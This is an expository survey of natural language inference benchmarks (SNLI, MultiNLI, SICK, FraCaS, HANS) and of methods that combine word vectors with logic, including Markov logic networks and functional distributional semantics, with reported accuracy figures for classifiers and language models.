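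Contradiction is also looser in SNLI than in formal semantics. After Bella wakes up in the four-animal model, "A dog is asleep" and "A dog is awake" are both true, so in formal semantics they do not contradict each other. Under SNLI's conventions they would, because both sentences are supposed to describe one photograph, and so presumably one dog. Bowman and colleagues discuss the sentences "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic". These contradict each other if they report the same event and are neutral if they don't, so the right label depends on an unstated assumption about reference.

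### Systems built on word vectors

Bizzoni and Dobnik used about the simplest possible method. They averaged the word2vec vectors in each sentence and took the cosine of the two averages. One text reported that the violinist Salvatore Accardo won the Paganini Competition in Rome. The cosine was 0.89 for the hypothesis that he won this competition and 0.78 for the hypothesis that he won the Nobel prize in literature.

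Other pairs got badly wrong scores. "Robinson was born in Ireland" scored only 0.54 with "Robinson was born on planet Earth", which follows from it. A sentence about the diet of all domestic animals scored 0.94 with the same sentence about all wild mountain animals, which does not follow. The average also ignores word order, so a hypothesis in which Rome won the competition in Accardo scored as high as the true one.

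A second version aligned the words of the two sentences in order and accepted a hypothesis if the average similarity per word was above 0.5. When the test contained only entailments and contradictions, its precision was 82 per cent on FraCaS and 74 per cent on RTE. But 203 of the 236 FraCaS problems and 410 of the 482 RTE pairs in this test were entailments, so accepting every hypothesis would have scored 86 and 85 per cent. When Bizzoni and Dobnik added the pairs whose answer is "unknown", precision fell to about 59 per cent on both datasets. Accepting every hypothesis would then have scored about 60 per cent on FraCaS and 50 per cent on RTE, so the method did better than that only on RTE, where more of the inferences depend on world knowledge.

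Systems trained on labelled pairs did better. Bowman and colleagues added up the GloVe vectors for the words in each SNLI sentence and trained a small neural network on each pair of sums. It was 75.3 per cent accurate, slightly below the 77.6 per cent of a network that processed the words in order. A similar system by Adina Williams and colleagues reached about 65 per cent on MultiNLI. Guessing would score about a third on either dataset. On SICK, the best system in a 2014 competition scored 84.6 per cent, against 56.7 per cent for always answering "neutral". Alice Lai and Julia Hockenmaier built that system by combining several measures of word similarity with features they chose by hand.

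### Hypotheses that give away the answer

In 2018 two groups, led by Suchin Gururangan and Adam Poliak, trained classifiers on the hypotheses alone, which gave them no way to tell what followed from the premises. Gururangan's was right 67 per cent of the time on SNLI and 54 per cent on MultiNLI, and Poliak's was right 69 per cent of the time on SNLI. The network that used the sums of GloVe vectors for both sentences had therefore beaten these classifiers by only six to eight points on SNLI.

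The clues, which researchers call annotation artefacts, came from the crowdworkers' habits. To write a sentence that had to be false, they often used a negative word or described the people in the picture as sleeping, so "nobody" and "sleeping" indicate a contradiction. To write one that had to be true, they often replaced a specific word with a more general one, so "animal" and "outdoors" indicate entailment. A classifier that labels any hypothesis containing "animal" as entailed makes the same mistake with sentences that earlier classifiers made with word pairs, when they learned only to recognise general words.

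Gururangan and colleagues then removed the SNLI test pairs that their classifier had got right. On the remaining "hard" pairs, which *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) describes as lacking such surface clues, the accuracy of one leading system fell from 84.7 to 69.4 per cent. On SICK, Poliak's classifier did no better than always giving the most common answer, but Lai and Hockenmaier found that they could detect 86 per cent of the contradictions just by looking for negative words.

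### Changing a single word

Max Glockner, Vered Shwartz and Yoav Goldberg (2018) tested whether systems trained on SNLI had learned how words relate to each other. The systems all used pretrained GloVe vectors. The researchers made each test sentence by replacing one word or short phrase in an SNLI premise. For example, if a man is holding a saxophone, "The man is holding an electric guitar" counts as a contradiction. If a girl is very sad, it follows that she is very unhappy.

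| Accuracy (%) | SNLI | Single-word changes |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7 | 51.9 |
| Residual-Stacked Encoder | 86.0 | 62.2 |
| ESIM | 87.9 | 65.6 |
| KIM, which also uses WordNet relations | 88.6 | 83.5 |
| looking the words up in WordNet | – | 85.8 |
| people | – | 94.1 |

About 87 per cent of the 8,193 new pairs were contradictions, so the low scores mostly reflect failures to detect that two words exclude each other. Vectors that place "west" next to "east" make this failure likely. KIM's high score is good evidence that the missing information was lexical, since KIM received WordNet's relations as an extra input. But the score doesn't show much skill beyond that, because labelling every pair a contradiction would have scored about 87 per cent.

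Larger networks didn't immediately solve the problem. *Combining Event Semantics and Degree Semantics for Natural Language Inference* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, still output "no" for a SICK inference that depended on a puppy being a dog.

### HANS and word overlap

When every word of a hypothesis in MultiNLI's training data also occurs in the premise, the premise usually entails the hypothesis (2,158 pairs, against 261 where it doesn't). Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen (2019) suspected that systems had learned to rely on this overlap instead of sentence structure. Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs built from templates. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, but half of the hypotheses do not follow. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor", and "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail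 "The actor danced".

McCoy and colleagues tested four systems trained on MultiNLI, including BERT. All four accepted nearly every hypothesis that followed from its premise, but their accuracy on hypotheses that didn't follow was far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. BERT had scored 84 per cent on MultiNLI itself. It improved greatly when the researchers added similar examples to the training data. BERT could evidently learn the difference, but little in MultiNLI required it to.

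A sum of word vectors ignores word order, so "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor" have the same vector. Any classifier that uses only these sums and predicts that the first sentence entails itself must also predict that it entails the second, regardless of its training data.

Other tests from this period also suggested that systems had learned particular datasets rather than inference in general. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Aarne Talman and Stergios Chatzikyriakidis in which BERT's accuracy fell considerably when it was trained on one dataset and tested on another. On FraCaS, logic-based systems easily beat networks trained on SNLI or MultiNLI. *Logical Inferences with Comparatives and Generalized Quantifiers* (2020) calls this predictable, since neither dataset was designed to teach logical or numerical inference.

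### How often people agree

Accuracy has a ceiling because people disagree about the answers. Bowman and colleagues had four more people label about a tenth of the SNLI pairs. All five labels, including the original writer's, matched for only 58 per cent of these pairs, and 89 per cent of individual labels agreed with the majority. In the MultiNLI item about the girlfriend, one of the four people who checked it chose "neutral".

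Yixin Nie and colleagues (2020) collected 100 labels for each of about 3,100 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs on which the original annotators had split three to two. Even with the extra labels, people still disagreed about many of the pairs. The systems of the time were almost perfect on pairs where people largely agreed, but barely better than guessing where opinion was divided.

A system that scores above 89 per cent on SNLI predicts the majority's answer better than a typical annotator does. Some of this advantage comes from guessing the majority's answer when annotators disagree, so the higher score doesn't mean the system is better at inference than people are.

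### Language models on the large datasets

Several systems have passed that mark. *Don't Learn, Ground* gives the best SNLI score as 94.7 per cent, from a version of the language model T5 trained with extra synthetic data. In April 2026, *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* reported 93.1 per cent for a large RoBERTa model trained on the task. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model with no such training, scored 87.9 per cent, and the older GPT-3.5 scored 66.7 per cent.

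The pattern is similar on MultiNLI. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (November 2026) reported 75.0 per cent for a Mistral model and 68.7 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, both prompted. T5, trained on the task, beat the prompted Gemma 2 9B by 11 points. Part of this advantage probably comes from learning the dataset's conventions during training, such as treating two sentences as descriptions of one scene. A prompted model has to infer them.

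### FraCaS and longer deductions

FraCaS results are harder to interpret. *COLE* (Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on a French version. The best score was 66.3 per cent, from GPT-4o-mini. Always answering "yes" would score about 59 per cent on the original problems, so this is a poor result for models that handle ordinary sentence pairs well.

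However, the benchmark may underestimate some of the models. GPT-5 scored 63.6 per cent across all 23 tasks, while the smaller GPT-5-mini scored 70.1. Claude Opus 4 scored 0 for exact matches on tasks that required copying a phrase from a text, apparently because it rephrased its answers. Some of the errors could therefore be failures to follow the required format. Beauchemin and colleagues also warn that the models may have seen the test data in training, since it is public, which would inflate their scores.

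In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) tested newer models in November 2026 on datasets designed around explicit logic. Given a set of premises, the models had to label a conclusion true, false or uncertain, except on PrOntoQA, which allowed only true or false. The table shows accuracy when the models gave only a label.

| Accuracy (%) | PrOntoQA | ProofWriter | FOLIO | ProverQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
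| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100.0 | 92.9 | 85.2 | 76.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100.0 | 89.8 | 84.6 | 71.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 83.6 | 84.1 | 71.9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 100.0 | 96.4 | 79.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.0 | 53.3 | 67.0 | 49.0 |

ProverQA, the hardest of the four, required six to nine steps of reasoning. When the researchers asked for a full proof, the models often derived correct intermediate facts but stopped before reaching the conclusion and answered "uncertain". The answers they gave with their proofs on ProverQA were 65.0 per cent accurate on average, and adding a theorem prover raised this to 78.8 per cent. Most of these models are the small, fast versions in their makers' ranges.

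### Quantifiers and negation

*Q-COMP*, a 2026 dataset, comes closer to formal semantics because it tests truth in a given situation. Each of its 14,160 items pairs a context with a description containing nested quantifiers, like "a child who has read every book on some shelf". The language model must find all the objects that fit the description, find one of them, or judge whether the description is true. Performance fell sharply as the nesting became deeper, and "all", "none" and "several" were particularly hard. A system that worked out the meaning of each part and combined the results, as formal semantics does, should not be so sensitive to depth.

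"All" and "some" are monotone, so "All dogs are asleep" entails "All small dogs are asleep", and "Some small dogs are asleep" entails "Some dogs are asleep". *In the Mood for Inference* (Noble, Blanck and Wijnholds, 2025) tested Zephyr-7B, a small model from 2023, on such inferences. The model recognised 58 per cent of the valid inferences as valid and 35 per cent of the invalid ones as invalid.

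Their other results show that accuracy depends heavily on the prompt. When Zephyr was told to write the sentences as logical formulas first, its accuracy rose from 3.5 to 82.5 per cent on contradictions involving quantifiers but fell from 96.9 to 29.2 per cent on neutral pairs. The prompt had mostly changed which answer the model tended to give. These figures are too old to indicate how current models handle monotonicity.

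Results on negation differ widely between models of about the same size. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (November 2026) tested several of them on 42,000 prompts that varied negation systematically. Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 were reliable, while OLMo 3 and Granite solved only parts of the task. Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 gave the same answer to nearly every prompt, so their scores contain little information about negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (July 2026) found that accuracy also changed greatly when a prefix such as "un-" replaced the word "not" and the content stayed the same.

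Larger models also have gaps in related areas, such as presupposition. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) tested words like *mo*, roughly "also". "Ken also came" presupposes, or takes for granted, that somebody else came. GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped by more than 50 per cent on 1,057 items that required recognising such presuppositions.

Some errors occur because models mishandle relations between words. Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez looked up relations between the words of each premise and hypothesis in ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and added them to the prompt. Accuracy rose by up to about 10 per cent for some language models, with the largest gains on pairs where the hypothesis did not follow. The models either lacked information such as the fact that dogs are distinct from cats, or did not use it reliably.

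None of these studies included the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so their failures belong to the particular models they name.

### What a high score shows

A language model's score on these datasets neither refutes nor confirms a limit on the word vectors it starts from. PrOntoQA is an especially clear example. It usually uses invented kinds, with rules such as "Every wumpus is a tumpus". Hardly anyone writes about wumpuses outside such puzzles, and the rules change from one puzzle to the next, so no vector learned in advance could contain the information that a wumpus is a tumpus. A model that answers correctly must get that information from the premises. Four of the five models in Canoğlu and Qara's test got every PrOntoQA item right.

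When a benchmark uses real words, its score doesn't show how a model reached its answers. A model that infers "An animal is asleep" from "A dog is asleep" may rely on something in the vector for "dog", on knowledge stored in a later layer, or on a comparison it makes only when both words are in the prompt. The cause of a failure is just as hard to identify. Llama 3.1 gave almost the same answer to every negation prompt, yet Diera and Scherp's probe could identify most hypernyms from its internal vectors.

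## Joining logical forms with word vectors

Some systems keep logic and word vectors in separate components, which makes it easier to tell what each contributes to an answer. Logic handles sentence structure and words like "not" and "every", while the vectors supply the relations between content words, such as nouns and verbs. *Combined Distributional and Logical Semantics* (Lewis and Steedman, 2013) shows why both are needed with the question "Did Google buy YouTube?" To answer it from "Google purchased YouTube", a system must treat "purchase" as meaning "buy". To answer it from "Google acquired every company", the system must also interpret "every". A system that ignores "not" will answer yes from "Google didn't takeover YouTube".

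Earlier logic-based systems took their word relations from databases such as WordNet and missed many inferences because the databases had gaps. A corpus covers far more words, so researchers hoped vectors could fill those gaps.

### From two sentences to a probability

A group at the University of Texas at Austin built a system of this kind over several years. *Montague Meets Markov* (Beltagy, Chau and colleagues, 2013) reports tests of an early version on standard datasets. *Representing Meaning with a Combination of Logical and Distributional Models* (Beltagy, Roller and colleagues, 2017) describes a much improved version.

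The system first parses the premise and the hypothesis into logical formulas. "A dog is asleep" becomes, roughly, ∃*x* (dog(*x*) ∧ asleep(*x*)), which means that something is both a dog and asleep. The formula for "An ogre loves a princess" also records who loves whom, so "A princess loves an ogre" gets a different formula. At this stage "dog" is only a label, with no connection to "animal".

Next, the 2017 system identifies the rules needed to prove the hypothesis from the premise. It cancels whatever the two formulas share and forms rules from what remains. With "A dog is asleep" and "An animal is asleep", "asleep" cancels and leaves the rule dog(*x*) → animal(*x*). The 2013 version had no such step and considered a rule for every pair of words in the two sentences.

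Each rule then gets a weight. In 2013 the weight came directly from the cosine of the two word vectors:

weight = ln( cos / (1 − cos) ) + 3

The 3 offsets the weight of −3 that the system gives every fact to make it improbable unless something supports it.

Finally, a Markov logic network computes the probability of the hypothesis. In ordinary logic, a situation that breaks a rule is impossible. In Markov logic it is only less probable, by an amount that depends on the rule's weight:

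P(situation) = exp( Σ *wᵢ nᵢ* ) / *Z*

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of rule *i*, *nᵢ* is the number of times the situation satisfies it, and *Z* makes the probabilities of all the situations add up to 1.

Suppose the sleeping dog in the premise is Rex. The only open question is whether Rex is an animal. If he is, the situation satisfies the rule, with weight *w*, but includes an extra fact, with weight −3, so its share is exp(*w* − 3). If he is not, it breaks the rule and adds no fact, so its share is exp(0) = 1. Therefore

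P(an animal is asleep) = exp(*w* − 3) / (exp(*w* − 3) + 1)

With some invented weights, this gives:

| Weight of "dog → animal" | Probability of "An animal is asleep" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.73 |
| 5.59 | 0.93 |
| infinite | 1 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the system would reject the hypothesis at a weight of 2 and accept it at 4. The weight of 5.59 comes from applying the 2013 formula to a cosine of 0.93, the similarity of "dog" and "animal" in the earlier four-word space. In a case this simple, the formula makes the probability equal to the cosine. "Dog" and "cat" had a cosine of 0.96, so the system would assign an even higher probability to "A cat is asleep" following from "A dog is asleep". In 2013 Beltagy and colleagues acknowledged that their similarity scores were symmetric and that they needed directional ones.

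Logic lets the system use each rule in more inferences. With the rule that every dog is an animal, the system can infer "An animal is asleep" from "A dog is asleep", and it can also infer "No dog is asleep" from "No animal is asleep". The second inference needs no new rule, because a sleeping dog would be a sleeping animal, which the premise rules out. The vectors don't have to represent "no" because the logical form does.

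To distinguish contradictions from neutral pairs, the system also computes the probability that the hypothesis is false. It labels the pair a contradiction if this probability is high and the probability that the hypothesis is true is low, and neutral if the two are close.

### Small worlds

The logical component also had to be changed, because a Markov logic network covers only a fixed list of individuals, normally the ones that the sentences introduce. If the premise is "Shrek is a green ogre", Shrek is the only ogre in the situation, so "All ogres are green" counts as true. The 2017 system therefore adds another ogre with no other specified properties, and accepts the hypothesis only if it can infer that this ogre is green too.

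Treating unsupported facts as false causes a similar problem. "An ogre loves a princess" does not mention snoring, so by default nobody snores and "No ogre snores" would follow from it. The researchers correct this by adding a modestly weighted assumption that an ogre snores. A premise that rules out snoring overrides the assumption, because premises have infinite weight.

The 2013 version's inference software could not handle nested quantifiers efficiently, so the researchers used a cruder solution and replaced "every" with "some" throughout. The change affected only about 5 per cent of the sentences, many of them misparsed anyway, but it removed one of the main reasons for using logic.

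### Results on SICK

For the 2017 version, Beltagy and colleagues replaced the cosine formula with a classifier trained to evaluate each rule. Its inputs include WordNet relations, cosines, and the differences between the two word vectors. They tested the system on SICK, which requires little outside knowledge. Each row of the table adds a component to the ones above it.

| Component | Accuracy (%) |
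|---|---|
| logic with no rules about content words | 63.5 |
| correction for negated hypotheses | 71.7 |
| matching of individuals across the two sentences | 73.4 |
| rules from the classifier | 83.0 |
| hand-written rules for "nobody" | 83.2 |
| second parser | 83.9 |
| hypernyms directly from WordNet | 83.9 |
| learned scaling of the weights | 84.3 |
| rules memorised from the training data | 85.1 |

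The third row is needed because SICK's annotators, like SNLI's, usually assumed that both sentences were about the same individuals.

The final score narrowly beat the 84.6 per cent of Lai and Hockenmaier's system, but only because of the memorised rules. These raised accuracy from 85.9 to 93.4 per cent on the training pairs but by less than a point on the test pairs, so they provide little evidence of how well the method would work on other sentences.

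The researchers also tested each source of word knowledge separately:

| What the classifier used to judge rules | Accuracy on SICK (%) |
|---|---|
| nothing (it rejected every rule) | 73.3 |
| composed vectors for whole phrases | 75.1 |
| differences between word vectors | 77.2 |
| cosines of word vectors | 77.7 |
| WordNet | 81.3 |
| all of these and some simpler features | 83.0 |
| the correct answer for every rule | 95.5 |

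These figures are more informative than most benchmark scores because the logic stays the same and only the word knowledge changes. With the right rules, the logical component gets nearly everything right. Most of the remaining errors come from misjudging which words entail which, and WordNet alone is more accurate on this task than any of the vectors alone. Adding all the other features to WordNet improves the result by less than two points.

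### Why the system still needed WordNet

Given a single cosine, the classifier got 50.0 per cent of rules between single words right, below the 56.6 per cent it would have scored by rejecting them all. One reason is that pairs with cosines between 0.90 and 0.99 were less likely to be entailments than pairs between 0.70 and 0.89, because the most similar words are often co-hyponyms. It is therefore a mistake to raise the weight whenever the cosine rises, as the 2013 formula does. Sorting cosines into ranges and using two vector spaces, one for topic and one for grammatical role, raised accuracy to 68.8 per cent.

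Even then, the classifier accepted many false rules. In a sample of 170 false rules, 67 were pairs of co-hyponyms and 33 were antonyms. Another 32, such as "stir" and "fry", depended on context. WordNet explicitly lists many hypernyms and antonyms, so it can correct the kinds of errors that similarity tends to cause.

The vectors were most useful where WordNet had gaps. About a quarter of the rules contained at least one pair of words whose relation the researchers could not determine from WordNet. The cosines helped identify entailments such as "swimmer" to "racer" and "eat" to "bite". These are plausible in a picture caption, but they aren't strict lexical entailments, since not every swimmer is a racer.

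WordNet also caused errors. It lists "man" and "woman" as antonyms, but annotators did not think that "A man is cutting a tomato" contradicts "A woman is cutting a tomato". The system also translated antonyms such as "tall" and "short" into the rule that something is tall if and only if it is not short. Under this rule, a person of average height counts as tall because they are not short.

The experiment also tests in a new way whether classifiers learn a relation or just recognise general words. Given the vector differences and their squares, the classifier judged 76.8 per cent of single-word rules correctly, compared with 73.2 per cent when given only the second word. Beltagy and colleagues conclude that it learned something about the relation. But when the full system used these rules on SICK, it did slightly better with the classifier given only the second word, at 79.9 per cent against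 79.2.

### Parser errors and slow proofs

When the parser makes a mistake, the prover gets the wrong formula, and good rules relating individual words may not help. In one example, the premise is "An ogre is jumping over a wall" and the hypothesis is "An ogre is jumping over the fence". SICK labels this pair an entailment, although a wall is not a fence. The parser analysed "over" as a preposition in the premise and as part of the verb in the hypothesis, so a rule from "wall" to "fence" was not enough to prove the hypothesis. The system solved this by creating a rule from the whole phrase "jump over wall" to "jump over fence".

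Inference is also slow. To check a formula, the network may have to try every individual in place of every variable. With *c* individuals and *v* variables there are *cᵛ* combinations, so ten individuals and six variables give a million. The 2017 system discards combinations that depend on unsupported facts, which left an average of six per hypothesis on SICK. About 1 per cent of the pairs still exceeded a two-minute limit.

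The early version had much more trouble with longer sentences. Of the 800 pairs from the first RTE challenge, half of which were entailments, it ran out of memory on 118 and treated them as non-entailments. It was 57 per cent accurate, compared with 52 per cent for an earlier system that used only logic and 49 per cent for adding up word vectors.

Logical structure could even be a disadvantage in rating how similar two sentences were. On descriptions of short videos, the system's scores correlated at 0.66 with human ratings. The correlation rose to 0.73 when the researchers stopped tracking who did what, so that the system treated "A man is walking and a woman is driving" the same as "A man is driving and a woman is walking". Adding word vectors together gave 0.78. Beltagy and colleagues blame parser errors and the data, which seldom tested sentence structure.

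### Clusters as logical symbols

Lewis and Steedman use distributional information before the logic begins. Their system groups expressions with similar meanings and gives each group a single logical symbol. "Shakespeare wrote Macbeth" and "Shakespeare is the author of Macbeth" both become

relation37(Shakespeare, Macbeth)

so one follows from the other without any extra rule. The system has no weights to compute at this point and can use an ordinary theorem prover.

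The system groups expressions by comparing the pairs of names they connect. "Write" and "author of" both connect Shakespeare with *Macbeth* and Dickens with *Oliver Twist*, so they have similar vectors. The system also sorts names into types such as people, places and dates, so it can use different symbols for "born in" in "Obama was born in Hawaii" and "Obama was born in 1961".

They tested the groups with 1,000 questions made from 2010 newspaper text, looking for answers in the previous year's text. Logic alone found 203 answers, of which 95.8 per cent were correct. With WordNet it found 211, of which 94.8 per cent were correct. With the groups, 94.1 per cent of the 250 most confident answers were correct, and 82.0 per cent of the top 500. Those 500 included about twice as many correct answers as either alternative found, so the corpus supplied relations that WordNet lacked.

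However, sharing a symbol makes two expressions equivalent, so this method cannot represent entailment in only one direction. The system grouped "was elected to" with "ran for". Anyone elected to Congress has normally run for it, but many people who run for Congress lose. Lewis and Steedman suggest arranging the groups in a hierarchy, which would bring back the problem of finding the direction of entailment.

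Their system also solved problems from the quantifier section of FraCaS. With hand-corrected grammar, it was 89 per cent accurate on problems with one premise and 80 per cent on those with several. With the parser's own output, accuracy fell to 70 and 50 per cent. None of these problems needed information about content words, so the scores measure the logic and the parser, not the groups.

### What heavy means in heavy traffic

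A fixed symbol for each word or group also hides how words affect each other. "Heavy" does not make the same contribution to "heavy traffic", "heavy bleeding" and "heavy smoker". Asher, Van de Cruys and colleagues (2017), in *Integrating Type Theory and Distributional Semantics*, use vectors to adjust the meanings of words inside a typed logic, which assigns every expression a type that determines what it can combine with. They represent an adjective and a noun as two linked conditions:

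heavy traffic(*x*) = heavy-for-traffic(*x*) ∧ traffic-when-heavy(*x*)

The logic determines the form of this representation, and the vectors help specify the two adjusted meanings by giving more weight to the features of each word that fit the other. On its own, "heavy" has neighbours such as "torrential", "thick" and "massive", but next to "traffic" its neighbours include "vehicular" and "peak". Similarly, "device" is close to "weapon" and "missile" after "explosive", but close to "sensor" and "equipment" after "electrical".

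Some inferences follow from the logical form alone. A small elephant is an elephant, and it is small for an elephant, but it need not be small. The researchers use the vectors to draw weaker inferences, which they mark with the operator "normally". The vectors suggest that heavy bleeding is normally sudden, prolonged and uncontrolled, though the same list includes "avoidable".

Two of the researchers judged the results for 246 combinations of an adjective and a noun. With the better of their two methods, the noun closest to the adjusted noun was a normal consequence of the phrase 59 per cent of the time, against 22 per cent without adjustment. For adjectives the figures were 32 and 18 per cent. Context evidently makes the neighbours more relevant, but many are still related to the phrase without being a consequence of it, such as "diarrhea" to "heavy bleeding".

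Asher and colleagues see "little theoretical or empirical grounds" for treating similarity as a probability, as the 2013 system did. But their own method requires sorting neighbours into consequences, causes and mere alternatives. They had no reliable way to do this automatically, so they describe their translation back into logic as preliminary.

### Language models as translators

Language models can now replace the specialised parser by translating a passage into formulas. A theorem prover or another solver then checks whether the conclusion follows. The solver applies exact rules, so mistakes can enter mainly through the translation.

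A prover can also finish a proof when a model stops too early, which is probably why adding one helped in Canoğlu and Qara's tests. Formulas are less dependable without a solver, as Zephyr's mixed results showed.

In the thesis *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models*, Zhang (2026) looks for some of the same control inside the model. Zhang reshaped the space of sentence vectors so that moving a vector changes a particular part of the sentence, such as its subject or verb. Zhang also labelled most of a set of 5,134 short inferences by type, such as substituting one noun phrase for another, and trained models with these labels. Zhang calls this control "quasi-symbolic".

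A solver still needs word knowledge. Tests such as PrOntoQA state the necessary rules in the premises, so the model only has to translate them. A SICK pair about a dog and an animal has no such rule, so the solver cannot connect the two words. The language model can add "Every dog is an animal" as an extra premise. Weighted rules supplied this knowledge in the Texas system, but an ordinary theorem prover treats every premise as certain. If the model adds "Every wall is a fence", the solver will prove whatever follows from it.

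## Learning truth functions from text

Weighted rules connect word vectors to logic only after the vectors have been trained. In *Functional Distributional Semantics*, Emerson and Copestake (2016) instead proposed learning each word's meaning from text as a function. The function for "dog" takes an entity and returns the probability that "dog" is true of it.

A truth function is not the same as an extension. *Semantic Composition via Probabilistic Model Theory* (Emerson and Copestake, 2017) describes a world that contains two black cats, a white cat, a bowl of rice and a carrot. The extension of "cat" is the set of three cats, so it changes when they have kittens. In this world, a truth function for "cat" only has to check whether an entity is animate, so it already covers the kittens. It would also accept a dog, so a function that is right about one small world can be wrong about a larger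 one.

The function also doesn't represent how common things are. Someone who has seen many peppers may conclude that blue ones don't exist, but might still call a blue one a pepper if they saw it. Emerson and Copestake keep these two kinds of knowledge in separate parts of the framework.

### Training on entities that nobody observes

The training data are sentences that a parser has turned into graphs. "A dog chased a cat" and "A cat was chased by a dog" have the same graph, which links "chase" to "dog" as the chaser and to "cat" as the thing chased. Emerson and Copestake treat the sentence as a description of three entities: the dog, the cat and the event of chasing. The text doesn't show these entities, so the program represents each as a list of unnamed features, which Emerson and Copestake later called a pixie. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the program has to infer which.

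They then assume that sentences arise in three steps:

1. A situation supplies feature lists for the three entities. Learned weights make some combinations likelier than others, such as the features of typical chasers with those of typical prey.
2. Each word in the vocabulary is true or false of each entity, with a probability that its truth function gives.
3. The writer picks one of the true words for each entity at random, favouring frequent words.

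The truth function has the same form as a logistic regression:

t(**x**) = 1 / (1 + e^−(**v** · **x** + *b*))

Here **x** is the entity's feature list, and **v** and *b* are the word's own weights. If "dog" has the weights (4, 2, −5) and *b* is −3, an entity with the features (1, 1, 0) gets a total of 3 and a probability of 0.95, while one with the features (1, 0, 1) gets a total of −4 and a probability of 0.02.

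Training adjusts all the weights to make the words observed in the sentences more probable. Because each chasing event has its own features, the system can learn that dogs chase cats and cats chase mice without also learning that dogs chase mice. There is no obvious way to record this distinction in a single vector for "chase".

The method has to search a very large space. With 1,000 features, of which 40 have the value 1, an entity has about 10⁷² possible feature lists. The 2016 program therefore took samples, repeatedly switching one feature on and another off and tending to keep changes that fitted the sentence better. Training from random weights was slow, so Emerson and Copestake started from word2vec vectors. They trained the model on 31 million combinations of a verb with its subject, object or both, taken from Wikipedia. On the nouns in SimLex-999, the model's similarity scores correlated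 with human ratings at 0.26, compared with 0.44 for word2vec trained on the same data.

### Similarity in context

In *Autoencoding Pixies*, Emerson (2020) replaced most of the search with a second neural network, which predicts the features of all the entities directly from the sentence graph. This network gives different features to the cutting events in "The gardener cut the grass" and "The child cut the cake", and one can then check whether "mow" or "slice" is true of each event.

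One of Emerson's tests used pairs of verbs with the same subject and object, such as "map show location" and "map express location". The system's score was the probability that the second verb was true of the event that the first described. These scores correlated with average human ratings at 0.50, compared with 0.45 for BERT and 0.35 for an earlier method that added word vectors. This is good evidence that separating events from words helps a model handle context, although BERT dates from 2018 and its score varied greatly with how Emerson phrased the input.

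Another test asked for the descriptions that match a noun, such as "device that an astronomer uses" for "telescope". The truth functions had a mean average precision of 0.19, about the same as BERT, while adding word vectors scored 0.47. The test included 27 wrong descriptions that contained the noun itself, such as "activity that soil supports" for "soil". Vector addition ranked each of them among the top four for its noun. The truth functions avoided this mistake, ranking them 171st on average, but they had learned too little about which things go together, such as astronomers and telescopes.

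### "Every dog is an animal" as a probability

Once entities have probabilities and words have truth functions, a quantified sentence becomes a conditional probability. Suppose there are only three kinds of entity, with these invented numbers:

| Entity | Share of all entities | Probability that "dog" is true | Probability that "animal" is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| spaniel | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| cat | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
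| carrot | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The probability that something is an animal, given that it is a dog, is

P(animal | dog) = Σ P(*x*) t_dog(*x*) t_animal(*x*) / Σ P(*x*) t_dog(*x*)

The bottom sum is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.20, and the top sum is 0.193, so P(animal | dog) is 0.97. In the other direction, P(dog | animal) is 0.193/0.5 = 0.39. The measure therefore has a direction, as the box ratios did, but its numbers could in principle come from text.

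In 2017 Emerson and Copestake proposed that "every" requires this probability to be exactly 1, "some" requires it to be above 0, and "most" requires it to be above one half. Emerson (2020), in *Linguists Who Use Probabilistic Models Love Them*, points out that this fails because the truth functions never return exactly 0 or 1. As a result, every sentence with "some" is true, including "Some dog is a carrot", and every sentence with "every" is false, including "Every dog is an animal" when the probability is 0.97.

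Emerson's solution is to treat a vague word as a range of precise words, each with a probability. If the only thing in the world is red with probability 0.7, then the precise versions of "red" that apply to it have a total probability of 0.7. "Everything is red" and "Something is red" are both true under those versions and false under the rest, so each has a probability of 0.7. In the same way, the probability of "Every dog is an animal" is the probability that precise versions of "dog" and "animal" satisfy the ordinary logical definition of "every".

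Considering all the precise versions takes a lot of computation. Generic sentences such as "Dogs are animals" take less, because Emerson lets them use the conditional probability itself, here 0.97. This fits evidence that children learn generics before words like "every". But a generic isn't equivalent to a universal statement. People accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria" although most mosquitoes don't, and Emerson explains this by saying that the sentence is informative because hardly any other animals carry malaria.

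### Hypernymy at a larger scale

Lo, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Inclusion Hypothesis and Quantifications*, tested whether truth functions learned from text get hypernymy right. Their version has no counterpart to the column of shares in the table above, so it cannot calculate P(animal | dog). They instead require "animal" to be more probable than "dog" for every possible entity. If no feature list is longer than 1, this holds when the following score is above 0:

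score(dog → animal) = (*b*_animal − *b*_dog) − |**v**_animal − **v**_dog|

The constant *b* determines how readily a word applies to any entity. A general word needs a higher constant than a specific one, and the difference must exceed the maximum amount by which an entity's features could favour the specific word. The hypernymy score is the difference minus this maximum. With **v** = (3, 1) and *b* = −4 for "dog", and **v** = (2, 1) and *b* = −1 for "animal", the score for "animal" as a hypernym of "dog" is 3 − 1 = 2. The reverse score is −3 − 1 = −4. Hypernymy is also transitive under this definition, and the score compares the two words with each other, which the linear classifiers for word pairs could not do.

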